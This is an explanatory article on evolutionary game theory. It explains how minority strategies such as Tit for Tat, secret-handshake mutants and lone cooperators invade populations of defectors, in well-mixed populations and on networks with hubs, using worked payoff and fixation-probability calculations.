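# How a minority strategy invades a population of defectors, and what network hubs change

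## The prisoner's dilemma on a network, and what counts as an invasion

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread through a population when those that earn more gain more offspring or imitators. Biologists first used it for animals, and researchers have since applied it to people and computer programs. Cooperation is one of its oldest problems. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its partner, while a defector gives up nothing and takes whatever benefit its partner provides. Small minorities with other strategies sometimes spread through a population of defectors, even though the defectors' advantage should prevent it. The minority are called the invaders and the defectors the residents. The outcome depends on who meets whom, how agents copy one another and, more than one might expect, how the researcher defines success.

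### The game

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T > R and P > S, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore both earn P when they could both have earned R.

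Most theoretical work uses one of two simplified versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and the ratio b/c measures the benefit per unit of cost. The "weak" prisoner's dilemma, which Martin Nowak and Robert May popularized in 1992 with simulations on a grid, has only one free parameter.

| Payoff | Who earns it | Donation game | Weak game |
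|---|---|---|---|
| T | a defector whose partner cooperates | b | b |
| R | a cooperator whose partner cooperates | b − c | 1 |
| P | a defector whose partner defects | 0 | 0 |
| S | a cooperator whose partner defects | −c | 0 |

The letter b means different things in the two games. In the donation game it is the benefit cooperators give each other, so a large b helps them. In the weak game it is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, usually between 1 and 2, and cooperators do worse as it grows. The weak game also penalises an invading cooperator less. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns zero, as a defector in its place would, whereas in the donation game it loses c to every neighbour. Some papers restore a small penalty. *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks* (Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco, 2017), for example, sets T = 1.4, R = 1 and S = 0 but makes P a small positive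 number, so that defecting against a defector earns slightly more than cooperating.

### Why cooperators lose when everyone meets everyone

In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If i of the N agents playing the donation game are cooperators, each cooperator has i − 1 other cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners. It loses c in every interaction, so on average it earns (i − 1)b/(N − 1) − c. A defector can meet all i cooperators and loses nothing, so on average it earns ib/(N − 1). *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* shows that a cooperator therefore earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector for any i.

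With 101 agents, b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator earns −1 and each defector earns 0.03. When 51 of the 101 cooperate, cooperators earn 0.50 and defectors 1.53. The gap is 1.03 in both cases. Adding cooperators raises everyone's income but does not narrow the gap, and copying depends on relative income.

In an infinitely large population, the share of cooperators changes at a rate proportional to their payoff minus that of defectors. This gap is always negative, so the share falls to zero from any starting point below 100%. In a finite population, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, a worse strategy sometimes takes over by chance alone. Any claim that cooperation has "won" therefore has to be compared with what chance alone would produce.

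### How the game runs on a network

On a network, each agent occupies a node and plays only against its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. The number of links is its degree. An agent is normally either a cooperator or a defector towards all its neighbours. In each round, the agents play all their neighbours, add up what they earned, compare themselves with one or more neighbours, and perhaps switch strategy. Earnings then go back to zero. In some simulations all agents can switch at the same moment; in others, such as those of Vilone and colleagues, only one randomly chosen agent can switch at a time.

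Links matter because they let cooperators cluster together. On a grid where every agent has four neighbours, again with b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator loses 4 and receives nothing, while each defector next to it earns 3. But a cooperator at the edge of a cluster, with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, loses 4 and receives 9, for a total of 5. If the defector it faces touches no other cooperator, that defector earns only 3, so the cooperator's strategy is the one worth copying.

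Whether the defector does copy it depends on the copying rule, and most of the simulations use one of two rules. Under the first, often called unconditional imitation, an agent always copies its best-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the agent did. Under the second, the replicator rule, an agent picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability that rises with the payoff gap. It never copies a neighbour that earned less. In the weak game with b = 1.5 on the four-neighbour grid, the largest possible gap is 6, so an agent that earned 1 copies a neighbour that it picks and that earned 4 with probability 3/6. A smoother variant, the Fermi rule, occasionally lets an agent copy a neighbour that earned less.

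Whether a grid helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on how agents copy their neighbours. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) simulated 10,000 agents on regular grids, where every agent has the same degree. They tested five copying rules across a wide range of games, with 100 runs for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only copying the best neighbour boosted cooperation substantially, and with the replicator rule the grid had a negligible effect. Earlier authors had described the benefit of spatial structure as robust, but Roca and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in the literature to the use of different copying rules.

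### Hubs and scale-free networks

Real networks rarely look like grids. On the web, for example, a few pages have a huge number of links and most have very few. A node with far more links than average is a hub. A network is scale-free when the share of nodes with degree k (k links) falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^γ for some exponent γ. With γ = 3, nodes with 20 links are one-eighth as common as nodes with 10. This is a slow decline compared with a network whose links join pairs of nodes at random, where the share of highly connected nodes falls exponentially and hubs are practically absent.

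*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) reported power laws in several large networks, with exponents of about 2.1 for links to web pages, 2.3 for film actors who had appeared together and roughly 4 for the power grid of the western United States. It also proposed that such networks could arise through preferential attachment. The network starts with a few nodes and gains one new node at each step. Each new node links to m existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to their current degree, so a node with 20 links is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a node with 2.

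In the model, the oldest nodes become hubs. A node's degree grows as m times the square root of t/s, where s is the step at which the node joined and t is the current step. With m = 2, a node that joined at step 100 has about 20 links by step 10,000, and one that joined at step 5,000 has about 3. The degree distribution follows a power law with exponent 3, whatever the value of m. Barabási and Albert checked that the power law requires both growth and preferential attachment. When new nodes chose their targets at random, the distribution declined exponentially instead. When they kept preferential attachment but fixed the number of nodes, the power law appeared early and then disappeared as links accumulated.

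*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) credits earlier models, including one that Price published in 1976, with the same cumulative advantage. It also notes a difference that matters for games. Networks grown by preferential attachment differ considerably from random networks that share only a power-law distribution of degrees. In a Barabási-Albert network the first nodes could link only to each other, so the biggest hubs are often neighbours. Vilone and colleagues instead used random networks, fixing each node's degree in advance and then joining nodes at random, with degree exponents as low as 1.6. Papers on "scale-free networks" may therefore cover rather different structures.

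### Summed or averaged earnings

When agents differ in degree, a model needs a rule for comparing the payoff of an agent with 100 partners to that of an agent with 3. The accumulated payoff is the sum of an agent's earnings over all its links, and the averaged payoff is that sum divided by the agent's degree. Suppose, with b = 3, that a defecting hub has 100 neighbours of whom 10 cooperate, and a defector with 3 neighbours has 2 who cooperate. The hub has the higher accumulated payoff, 30 against 6, but the lower averaged payoff, 0.3 against 2.

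Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, show that when all agents have the same degree, as on a grid, switching between total and average payoffs only changes how strongly payoffs influence copying. On a network with hubs, the choice can change the outcome, because averaging can remove the advantage that hubs otherwise give to cooperators.

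There are arguments for both summing and averaging payoffs. Vilone and colleagues favour the sum because more interactions generally do bring more income, and because people and animals seldom have the information to work out anyone's average. But nobody can interact without limit, and Maciejewski and colleagues note that a hub may not have time to play all its neighbours before somebody switches strategy. Summing also makes the zero point of the payoffs matter. Adding 1 to every entry in the payoff table gives an agent with 100 links 100 more and an agent with 3 links only 3 more, although the dilemma is unchanged. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) examines technical problems of this kind, because most papers at the time used accumulated payoffs. Setting the payoff between two defectors to exactly zero therefore affects the results, because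 a defecting hub among defectors then gets nothing for its many links.

### Four results that all pass for success

Survival, the weakest outcome, means that some cooperators remain when the simulation stops, even if they have fallen from half of the population to a twentieth.

Growth means that the final share of cooperators exceeds the initial share. Vilone and colleagues reserve the term "proper invasion" for this, and invasion in general is best understood the same way: the minority increases its share but need not take over. Fixation is the complete takeover, after which no residents remain and nothing further can change without errors or new arrivals.

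Published averages can hide the difference between stable coexistence and takeover in only some runs. If cooperators hold 30% of the population at the end, averaged over 2,000 runs, they may have held about 30% in every run, or they may have taken over completely in 600 runs and died out in the other 1,400.

Mathematical work tends to use a fourth standard, which compares the invader's chance of taking over with the chance it would have if payoffs had no influence on copying. In that case, strategies would still spread and vanish at random, and eventually the whole population would carry the strategy of one of its original members. A newcomer placed at random among N agents has a 1/N chance of being that member. Wang and Su (2026) still use this benchmark in *Public goods games on any population structure*, where they say that selection favours cooperation if a single, randomly placed cooperator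 takes over with a probability above 1/N.

A strategy that selection favours in this sense can still be unlikely to take over. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives the example of one player of Tit for Tat, a strategy that copies its partner's previous move, in a population of 100 where everyone else always defects. Its chance of fixation is 0.013, which is higher than the neutral 0.01 but still means it fails 987 times in 1,000.

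On a network with hubs, the benchmark also depends on where the newcomer starts. Maciejewski and colleagues worked this out for a star, a single hub joined to many outer nodes that have no other links. Agents there reconsider their strategy at random moments by looking at a random neighbour. With 100 outer nodes, a newcomer with no payoff advantage takes over with probability 0.5 from the hub and 0.005 from any one outer node, which averages to 1/101 across all nodes. A cooperator that took over from the hub in 30% of runs would therefore succeed about thirty times as often as the 1/101 average, but still less often than a newcomer whose payoffs had no effect. Any comparison between invaders on hubs and invaders elsewhere has to account for this. If a randomly chosen agent instead imposes its strategy on a random neighbour, hubs lose their strategy most often, and a newcomer does better starting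 on a node with few links.

### Starting at half

*Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* separates the question of how cooperation can spread in a population made up only of defectors from the question of how a cooperative population keeps cheaters out. Many simulations address neither question directly, because they start with a random half of the agents cooperating, as Roca and colleagues did by default.

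A run that starts with 50% cooperators does not test invasion by a small minority. On a grid with eight neighbours per agent and cooperators scattered at random, the chance that a given cooperator has no cooperating neighbour is about 0.4% if cooperators make up half the population and 92% if they make up 1%. The clusters that protect cooperators are therefore present from the start at 50%, but would have to form during the run at 1%.

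Roca and colleagues tried starting shares of a third, a half and two thirds, and the result barely changed when agents copied their best neighbour. They explain that a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to grow across the whole grid in the games where cooperation wins, and that a random start nearly always contains one. The arithmetic supports this for the shares they tried, since a start at one third on 10,000 nodes produces about 27 such blocks by chance. At 1%, the chance of getting any such block is about one in 50 million.

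## A few reciprocators among defectors in a mixed population

An agent that cooperates with everyone needs partners that cooperate too, and when cooperators start at 1% of the population, it rarely meets one. Repeated meetings with the same partner improve a minority's prospects because an agent can stop helping a partner that defects. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton analysed this case in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). In their analysis, the residents always defect and the invaders play Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

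### Four payoffs and two thresholds

Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after every round the same two agents play again with probability w = 0.9. A pairing then lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average.

Two Tit for Tat players cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 3 × 10 = 30 each. Two defectors earn 1 × 10 = 10 each. When a Tit for Tat player meets a defector, it earns 0 in the first round and the defector earns 5. Both then earn 1 in each of the nine later rounds, so the Tit for Tat player totals 9 and the defector totals 14.

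| | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Always defecting earns | 14 | 10 |

A lone Tit for Tat player among 99 defectors earns 9 against each of them. Each defector averages 10.04, since 98 of its 99 possible partners give it 10 and one gives it 14. The newcomer is about a point behind, and no other strategy would have put it ahead, because the most it could earn against partners who always defect is 10, by always defecting itself. Always defecting therefore resists any invader that arrives alone, whatever the payoffs and however long the pairings last.

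Suppose the invaders arrive as a small group whose members have a share p of their meetings with each other. The invaders are so rare that residents almost never meet one and still earn 10. An invader earns 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p on average, which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If meetings are random, invading reciprocators with a population share x meet each other with probability x and earn 9 + 21x on average. Defectors also meet reciprocators, so they earn 14x + 10(1 − x), or 10 + 4x. The invaders earn more when 17x > 1, which means their share must exceed 1/17, about 5.9%. The coefficient is 17 rather than 21 because a defector earns 4 extra points whenever it meets a reciprocator.

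The two thresholds are close in value but require very different numbers of reciprocators. In a population of a million, the random-meeting threshold requires almost 59,000. A few dozen could meet the clustering threshold, provided that one in twenty of their meetings is with another member of the group. Weaker clustering still reduces the number needed. Suppose an invader meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, a fraction x of whom are reciprocators. Its advantage over a defector is then 21r + 17(1 − r)x − 1. If r is 3%, which is too low for clustering alone to succeed, the invaders need to make up 2.2% of the population instead of 5.9%.

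Longer pairings lower both thresholds, because a reciprocator loses to a defector only in the first round but gains from cooperating with another reciprocator in every round. With n rounds on average and the same payoffs, the thresholds are 1/(2n + 1) and 1/(2n − 3).

| Average rounds | Share of meetings needed, clustered invaders | Share of population needed, random meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 100% |
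| 4 | 11.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 289 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

When each pair plays only two rounds, Tit for Tat cannot invade through random meetings, whatever its share of the population, but a group of Tit for Tat players can invade if a little over a fifth of their meetings are with each other.

Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. A defector in a population of Tit for Tat players earns 14 from the residents and 10 from other defectors, while the residents earn 30 from each other. Any mixture of 14 and 10 is less than 30, so a group of defectors does no better than a single one.

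### How chance carries one reciprocator past the threshold

The 1/17 threshold comes from a model of an infinitely large population, in which the reciprocators' share always shrinks if it is below the threshold. In a population of 100, reciprocators out-earn defectors once there are eight reciprocators. Their number could grow from one to eight by chance.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculated how often this luck is enough. In their model, one agent reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. If f is the fitness of an invader and g that of a resident when there are i invaders, the probability that a single invader eventually takes over is

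ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(gₖ/fₖ)), summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

Each ratio above 1 is a stage at which selection pushes the invaders back, and each such stage makes ρ smaller.

For the four payoffs above, with fitness equal to payoff and N = 100, the formula gives ρ = 4.2%, compared with 1% under neutral drift. Selection therefore favours the lone reciprocator on balance, even though it starts at a disadvantage. If new reciprocators keep appearing, one will succeed after about 24 attempts on average.

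A single reciprocator's chance of taking over depends strongly on population size. With 1,000 agents, the same calculation gives roughly 0.07%, below the 0.1% expected under neutral drift, because reciprocators must drift up to about 60 before their payoffs help them. Very small populations are also bad for reciprocators, because an agent that helps one of its few competitors falls behind that competitor. Nowak and colleagues found that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

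Crossing the threshold does not guarantee success either. Ten Tit for Tat players among 100 are already past it, and under this process they take over about 55% of the time. In a 2026 simulation, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, ten reciprocators that remembered two rounds took over a population of 90 defectors in all 50 runs, for each of three strategies. This is good evidence that a 10% minority can win under that simulation's copying rule, but it does not explain how the first ten reciprocators arose.

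### The one-third rule

The exact formula simplifies when selection is weak. Nowak and colleagues set fitness to 1 − s + s × payoff, where s measures how strongly the payoff affects fitness. At s = 0 agents reproduce at random, and at s = 1 fitness equals the payoff. When s is very small and the population size N is large, a single invader takes over with a probability above 1/N if its threshold share is below one third. In the example, Tit for Tat's threshold is 1/17, well below one third. With these payoffs, the threshold is below one third whenever pairings last more than three rounds on average.

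*The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) traces the one third to the typical course of an invasion. Most attempts die out early, so an invasion spends more of its time with few invaders than with many. When payoffs have almost no influence, the expected number of changes while there are j invaders is proportional to N − j. Averaged over the whole attempt, one third of the partners that an agent meets are invaders and two thirds are residents. The rule compares what invaders and residents earn against that mixture. Tit for Tat earns (30 + 9 + 9)/3 = 16 and a defector earns (14 + 10 + 10)/3 = 11.3.

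The one-third rule is exact under weak selection, but the effect whose direction it predicts is tiny there. With N = 100 and s = 0.0001, the lone reciprocator's chance of taking over rises only from 1% to about 1.02%. As selection strengthens, the invader's early disadvantage matters more, and Ohtsuki and colleagues show that the threshold must lie further and further below one third. In the limit, according to the review *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), the condition becomes the one for infinite populations, in which a lone Tit for Tat player always fails. That is why a threshold of 1/17 was still too high for the 1,000 agents whose fitness equalled their payoff.

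*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out that the rule's derivation also has to make selection weak first and the population large afterwards, and suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates. Because the rule assumes weak selection, it is a poor guide to simulations in which agents always copy their best-earning neighbour, where selection is strong.

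### The secret handshake

Tit for Tat loses one point finding out that its partner is a defector. An invader that could tell in advance would avoid this loss. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined a mutant that carries a signal that does not reduce its payoff, cooperates with partners that carry it too, and treats everyone else as the residents do. Robson called this the secret handshake.

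The mutant strategy works even if each pair meets only once. Against a resident, the mutant defects and earns 1, the same as residents earn from each other. Against another mutant, it earns 3. If mutants make up a share x of the population and meetings are random, they average 1 + 2x while residents average 1, so mutants do better at any share above zero. A single mutant earns the same as a resident. In the finite-population model above, with N = 100 and fitness equal to payoff, a single mutant takes over in about 10% of attempts, more than twice as often as a lone Tit for Tat player.

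Once the handshake has spread, defectors can exploit it by giving the signal too. Such a faker earns 5 from every handshaker, while handshakers earn 3 from each other, so fakers spread until everyone signals and everyone defects. Robson accepted this for the one-shot game, where mutants reach the better outcome "temporarily but not permanently". In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found that mutants with a new handshake can then invade the fakers, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutations become very rare, cooperation prevails half the time on average. In their simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods.

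*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) summarises two other objections to the handshake's first step, raised by Wärneryd, Schlag and others. If the residents already use every available signal, the mutants have none left to recognise each other by. Residents may also respond to an unfamiliar signal in a way that leaves the mutants worse off than the residents.

Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer proposed that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude act as hard-to-fake signals in people, because their outward signs are difficult to produce at will. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports one test in which defectors could not be detected from small talk. Making the signal costly does not fully solve the problem either. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), cooperation in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma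 survived but never took over, and it remained open to exploitation.

A partner's past behaviour can also serve as a signal, but it supports cooperation only under some payoffs. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied strangers who meet once and see a few of each other's past actions, in a population where a small fraction of agents stick to fixed strategies. If defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) than against a defector (P − S), always defecting is the only equilibrium that survives. Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs meet this condition, since T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. The temptation to defect is then greatest against partners who look cooperative, so an agent that cooperates only sometimes would do so with partners who look like defectors, which gives agents with bad records an advantage. When the inequality is reversed, cooperation can last if agents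 see at least two past actions, cooperate with partners who show no defections and defect against those who show two.

Robson was more optimistic about the repeated game, where he thought cooperation "ultimately inevitable". The payoffs above suggest why. If the mutants use the signal to find each other and then play Tit for Tat, they earn 30 from one another, while a faker that gives the signal and defects earns 14 from each of them. Handshakes can also emerge from the moves themselves. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, a 2018 study that trained strategies for the repeated game by simulated evolution, some strategies learned to signal by defecting early on and then to cooperate with copies of themselves. Training favoured strategies that used as few of these defections as possible and avoided them in the first round, when some opponents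 retaliate harshly.

### Conditional and unconditional cooperators

The reciprocators' success depends heavily on cooperating conditionally. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 from another cooperator but 0 from a defector, while the defector earns 50. If agents meet at random and x is the share that always cooperate, these cooperators average 30x and defectors average 10 + 40x, so the cooperators do worse at every share.

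| Invader | Earns from a defector (a defector earns 10) | Share of meetings needed, clustered invaders | Share of population needed, random meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 1/3 | cannot invade |
| Tit for Tat | 9 | 1/21 | 1/17 |
| Secret handshake | 10 | anything above 0 | anything above 0 |

All three invaders gain only from meeting their own kind, so each needs some assortment, from either clustering or numbers, and the strategy determines how much. Conditional play accounts for most of the reduction, because it limits the loss to a defector to a single round and so cuts the required clustering to a seventh. Recognition removes the remaining loss, but only until defectors copy the signal, which they can do without giving up any payoff. To pass as a reciprocator for ten rounds, a defector would have to cooperate in most of them.

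Unconditional cooperators lose their advantage as they spread, because defectors meet more of them. If they meet their own kind with probability 0.4 and otherwise meet partners at random, they invade but stop spreading at a third of the population. Tit for Tat's advantage, by contrast, grows with its share. In most network models, however, agents treat all their neighbours alike and cannot withdraw cooperation from only the one that defects, so the links must bring cooperators together more often than chance would.

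## One cooperator placed on a hub or on a low-degree node

A lone cooperator's position in a network affects its chances of spreading in two ways. It determines how often other agents copy the cooperator's strategy, which matters even when payoffs have no influence. It also determines how much the cooperator and its rivals earn. When selection is weak, the first effect is much larger, so measuring it separately is useful.

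### Copying and exporting without payoffs

Two models describe how strategies spread when payoffs have no effect. In the voter model, a randomly chosen agent copies the strategy of a random neighbour. In the invasion process, a randomly chosen agent imposes its strategy on a random neighbour. The two models are equivalent on a grid because every agent has the same degree. On networks with hubs, however, Antal, Redner and Sood (2006) found in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs* that a single newcomer's chance of fixation is proportional to its degree k in the voter model and to 1/k in the invasion process.

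Under copying, every agent is equally likely to be the one choosing a neighbour to copy. A hub is the neighbour of many agents, so others copy it many times before it copies anyone. Under exporting, every agent sends out its strategy equally often. A hub has many neighbours that may send it theirs, so it usually loses its own strategy before passing it on.

*Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) derives the exact probabilities from a quantity that stays constant on average. Under copying, this quantity is the invaders' share of the total weight, where each agent's weight equals its degree. Suppose two linked agents have different strategies, and one has 10 links and the other has 2. In each step, the first copies the second with probability 1/N × 1/10, which moves 10 units of weight, and the second copies the first with probability 1/N × 1/2, which moves 2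 units. The expected gain and loss are therefore both 1/N. The same holds for every link between agents with different strategies, so the invaders' expected share stays constant. Their share must eventually reach 0 or 1, so the probability that it reaches 1 equals their starting share. Under exporting, the same argument works with weights of 1/k, where k is the agent's degree.

On a star with ten outer nodes, or leaves, the hub has degree 10 and each leaf has degree 1.

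| Newcomer starts on | Chance of fixation, copying | Chance of fixation, exporting |
|---|---|---|
| the hub | 10/20 = 1/2 | 0.1/10.1 = 1/101 |
| one particular leaf | 1/20 | 1/10.1 = 10/101 |
| a random node | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The hub is ten times as good a start as a leaf under copying and ten times as bad under exporting.

The rule depends only on the invaders' total weight, so it also covers groups. In a network of 1,000 agents with an average of eight links each, a newcomer on a node with 80 links has an 80/8,000 = 1% chance of taking over under copying. Twenty newcomers on nodes with four links each together have the same chance. Under exporting, the twenty are 400 times as likely to take over as the one on the hub.

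Antal and colleagues also gave the newcomer a small, constant fitness advantage s. Under copying, the newcomer takes over with probability s × k × (average degree)/(average squared degree), assuming that the degrees of neighbouring nodes are unrelated and that the network is large enough for the advantage to outweigh chance. For example, s could be 2% in a network where 90% of nodes have 4 links and 10% have 44, giving an average degree of 8.

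| Starting node | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|
| Hub with 44 links | 3.4% |
| Node with 4 links | 0.3% |
| Random node | 0.6% |
| Any node, if all nodes had 8 links | 2% |

A newcomer benefits from starting on a hub, but one that starts at random does better on a network without hubs. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, explains that a few hubs control many low-degree neighbours, which makes the effective number of independent agents smaller than N. Here that number is 0.31 N, so chance plays a larger part.

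### A cooperator on a regular network

A cooperator has no constant advantage, because its payoff depends on its neighbours' strategies. The standard way to add the game to the copying model is death-birth updating. A randomly chosen agent "dies", and one of its neighbours fills the vacancy, with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. In social terms, the agent reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring neighbours that earned more. If payoffs don't affect fitness, this is the voter model.

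In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that selection favours a single, randomly placed cooperator if b/c > k. The rule holds for weak selection on large networks where every agent has the same degree k and k is much smaller than N.

A cooperator competing with a defector for a vacancy loses c for each of its k neighbours, or ck in total. But it also tends to have more cooperating neighbours, because copying keeps like strategies next to each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that, leaving aside the vacancy, it has on average exactly one more than the defector, which gives it an extra b. Its net advantage is therefore b − ck. On a grid with four neighbours and c = 1, that is −1 if b = 3 and +1 if b = 5.

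The result depends on the copying rule. If the reconsidering agent can also keep its own strategy, with probability proportional to its fitness, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2, because defectors next to cooperators earn high payoffs and tend to keep defecting. Under birth-death updating, where agents reproduce in proportion to fitness and replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation because the competitors are direct neighbours. The cooperator's extra cooperating neighbour is offset by the defector's link to the cooperator itself, so both receive the same benefit but only the cooperator pays c.

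The original derivation was an approximation, which *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) called "clever, but nonrigorous". The exact benefit-to-cost threshold is now known to be k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) for a finite regular network of N agents with k neighbours each. For 100 agents it is 4.3 with four neighbours each and 12.3 with ten. When each agent is linked to half of the population or more, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

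For networks with unequal degrees, Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed using the average degree as k, though the resulting condition matched their simulations slightly less well on scale-free networks than on random ones. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) derived the same condition with a different approximation. It also found that a cooperator's chance of fixation still rises with its degree once the game is added, and that payoffs matter less as degrees become more unequal. If a cooperator instead pays one fixed cost and divides one fixed benefit among its neighbours, the threshold falls to the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is 4.4 instead of 8 in the network with 4-link and 44-link nodes.

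### The threshold on any network

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, replaced these approximations with an exact formula for weak selection, which they derived by tracing strategies backwards in time. Under death-birth updating, each agent took its strategy from a neighbour, which took it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. When payoffs have no effect, this history is a random walk on the network. If the walks from two agents have met, both agents inherited their strategy from the same source, so they have the same strategy.

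Let tₙ be the average time until two walkers meet if they start at the two ends of an n-step random walk. Selection favours a randomly placed cooperator if

b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂,

so the critical b/c is t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The subscripts follow from who competes with whom. Two agents competing for a vacancy are both neighbours of the vacated node, so they are two steps apart. The cooperator receives benefits from agents one step away, and its rival receives them from agents three steps away from the cooperator. A longer meeting time means two agents spend more time with different strategies. Therefore, t₃ − t₁ measures how much more often the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than its rival's neighbours do, and t₂ measures how often the rival avoids the cost that the cooperator pays.

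The formula can be checked on a ring of 100 agents, where two walkers d places apart take d(100 − d) steps on average to meet. A one-step walk ends one place away, so t₁ = 99. A two-step walk ends where it began half of the time and two places away otherwise, so t₂ = 98. A three-step walk ends one place away three times in four and three places away otherwise, so t₃ = 147. The threshold is 98/(147 − 99) = 2.04, which equals the exact value for a regular network and is close to the degree of 2.

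Allen and colleagues calculated the b/c threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes, including several types with hubs. In 71% of them, selection favoured cooperation when b/c was above the threshold, which always exceeded the average degree. In the rest, selection could not favour cooperation at any b/c. Networks with identical lists of degrees sometimes had different thresholds, so the number of hubs is not enough to predict the threshold.

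### One star and many stars

On a single star, a walk alternates between the hub and the leaves. After one step or three, its ends are always the hub and a leaf, so t₃ = t₁ and no finite b/c favours cooperation. A leaf can copy only the hub, whatever the hub earns, so payoffs matter only when the hub reconsiders its strategy. All the leaves have then received the same benefit from the hub, but the cooperating leaves have paid c, so the hub is more likely to copy a defecting leaf than it would be if payoffs had no influence. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them would not change this, since each leaf has one link.

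Even so, a cooperator on the hub of a ten-leaf star takes over in just under half of all runs when selection is weak.

Joining two stars at their hubs lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2, and joining them through a leaf of each lowers it to 3. If m stars have hubs that are each linked to all the others, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 2 for three stars and 1.61 for ten, and approaches 3/2 as m grows. These values hold when each star has many leaves. The limit of 3/2 is below the average degree of such a network, which is about 2.

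The threshold is low because whole stars compete with each other. Leaves copy their hub, and a hub nearly always copies one of its leaves, so everyone in a star soon plays the same strategy. The hub and leaves of a cooperating star then earn about b − c on average, and those of a defecting star earn about 0. Occasionally a hub copies another hub, and payoffs favor cooperation whichever hub is updating. A defecting hub compares its leaves with a cooperating hub that earns b − c more than they do, while a cooperating hub compares its leaves with a defecting hub that earns b − c less. With selection strength δ, hubs therefore switch to cooperation more often than to defection, by a factor of about 1 + 2δ(b − c).

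After a hub switches to cooperation, cooperation still has to spread to its leaves. While the star contains both strategies, cooperating leaves earn c less than defecting ones, which reduces the factor by about δc. Cooperation gains overall if 2(b − c) > c, or b/c > 3/2.

With only a few stars, the first cooperator's starting position also matters. A cooperator on a hub has to spread to the leaves, while one on a leaf first has to get the hub to copy it rather than defecting leaves with higher payoffs. For two joined stars, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2 for a start on a hub and 3 for a start on a leaf, each measured against the chance that a newcomer without payoffs would have from that node. The threshold for a random start, 5/2, lies between them.

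With 100 leaves per star, those baseline chances are 25% for a hub and 0.25% for a leaf. At b/c = 2.5, weak selection raises the chance for a cooperator on the hub slightly above 25% and lowers the chance for one on a leaf slightly below 0.25%. Payoffs favour the hub, but the hundredfold difference exists even without them.

All these thresholds assume weak selection and averaged payoffs. Hubs can have a much larger role in simulations with accumulated payoffs, and Allen and colleagues also derived a version of the formula for that case. As for weak selection, their simulations on networks of 100 agents matched the predicted thresholds when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5%.

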